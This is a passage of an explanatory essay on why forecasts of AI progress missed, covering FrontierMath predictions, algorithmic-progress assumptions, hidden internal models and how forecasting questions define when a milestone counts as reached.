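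Todd made the same compromise. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. If the release lag was about four months, a laboratory may already have had a model that beat his 2026 forecast when he made it. Inside knowledge would have improved that forecast a lot, but a lead of two to six months can account for only a small part of the error in his 2030 forecast, which was more than three years.

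He gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores rise. On the lower part of an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Since he had no access to unreleased models, this is fairly good evidence that he could have avoided most of the error with public information.

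Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Secrecy can't explain an error of 28 years, especially since OpenAI announced the result almost as soon as it had it.

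Cotra's older, well-known model of when training a transformative AI would become affordable failed for a similar reason. According to a retrospective quoted in a LessWrong comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the model predicted spending and the price of computing well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, mainly on the basis of one paper about image recognition, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve about 4-fold at the lower rate and 243-fold at the higher one. Six months of hidden progress at the higher rate would be only a 1.7-fold improvement.

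Hidden models therefore matter most for forecasts of the next few months. In forecasts several years ahead, choosing the wrong trend causes far larger errors than missing a hidden model. A hidden change in the trend itself would also affect long-range forecasts, so METR's assessment could reasonably change them, though a single unreleased model should not.

### When does a forecast come true?

Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether the question asks when a system will exist or when it will be announced. If a laboratory builds a system and tells nobody, people outside the laboratory can't say when it came into existence. Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events, avoids this problem in its best-known AGI question by asking when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so an unannounced system doesn't count, however capable it is.

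That wording makes the question possible to settle, but it turns part of the forecast into a prediction about publicity. Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice can matter even in an ordinary case:

| What the question asks | When the answer became yes |
|---|---|
| Does a laboratory have this model? | Some time before April 2026 |
| Has the laboratory announced it? | April 2026 |
| Has METR published its time horizon? | 8 May 2026 |
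| Can anyone use a model of this class? | 9 June 2026 |

A lag of a few months makes little difference to a forecast for 2040, but it matters a lot to a forecast for 2027. With a four-month lag, a system has to exist by the end of August 2027 for the public to have it by the end of the year. Two people with the same beliefs about the technology could give quite different probabilities if one is predicting when a lab will have the system and the other when the public will. Comparing a Metaculus median with the AI Futures Project's dates has this problem, and the two also define the systems differently.

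The project forecasts internal milestones, which are closer to what its forecasters care about, because an AI that automates research can speed up progress without being sold. But these milestones are hard to check. One is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. That choice is hypothetical, and the company itself may not know which it would make. The question in OpenAI's survey about giving up headcount is close to this one, so if an outside evaluator ran such surveys regularly, they could show when the milestone was near.

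The forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. If companies slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast for that year will remain untested, and forecasters and critics will have to argue about what would have happened without the slowdown.

Question writers could remove some of this ambiguity by stating whether internal use counts, who has to confirm it, and what happens if a company reveals in 2028 that it had the system in 2027. Allowing later corrections is more accurate, but forecasters wait longer for their scores. They would get a quicker answer from a rule based on announcements, though it would give the companies some control over the date.
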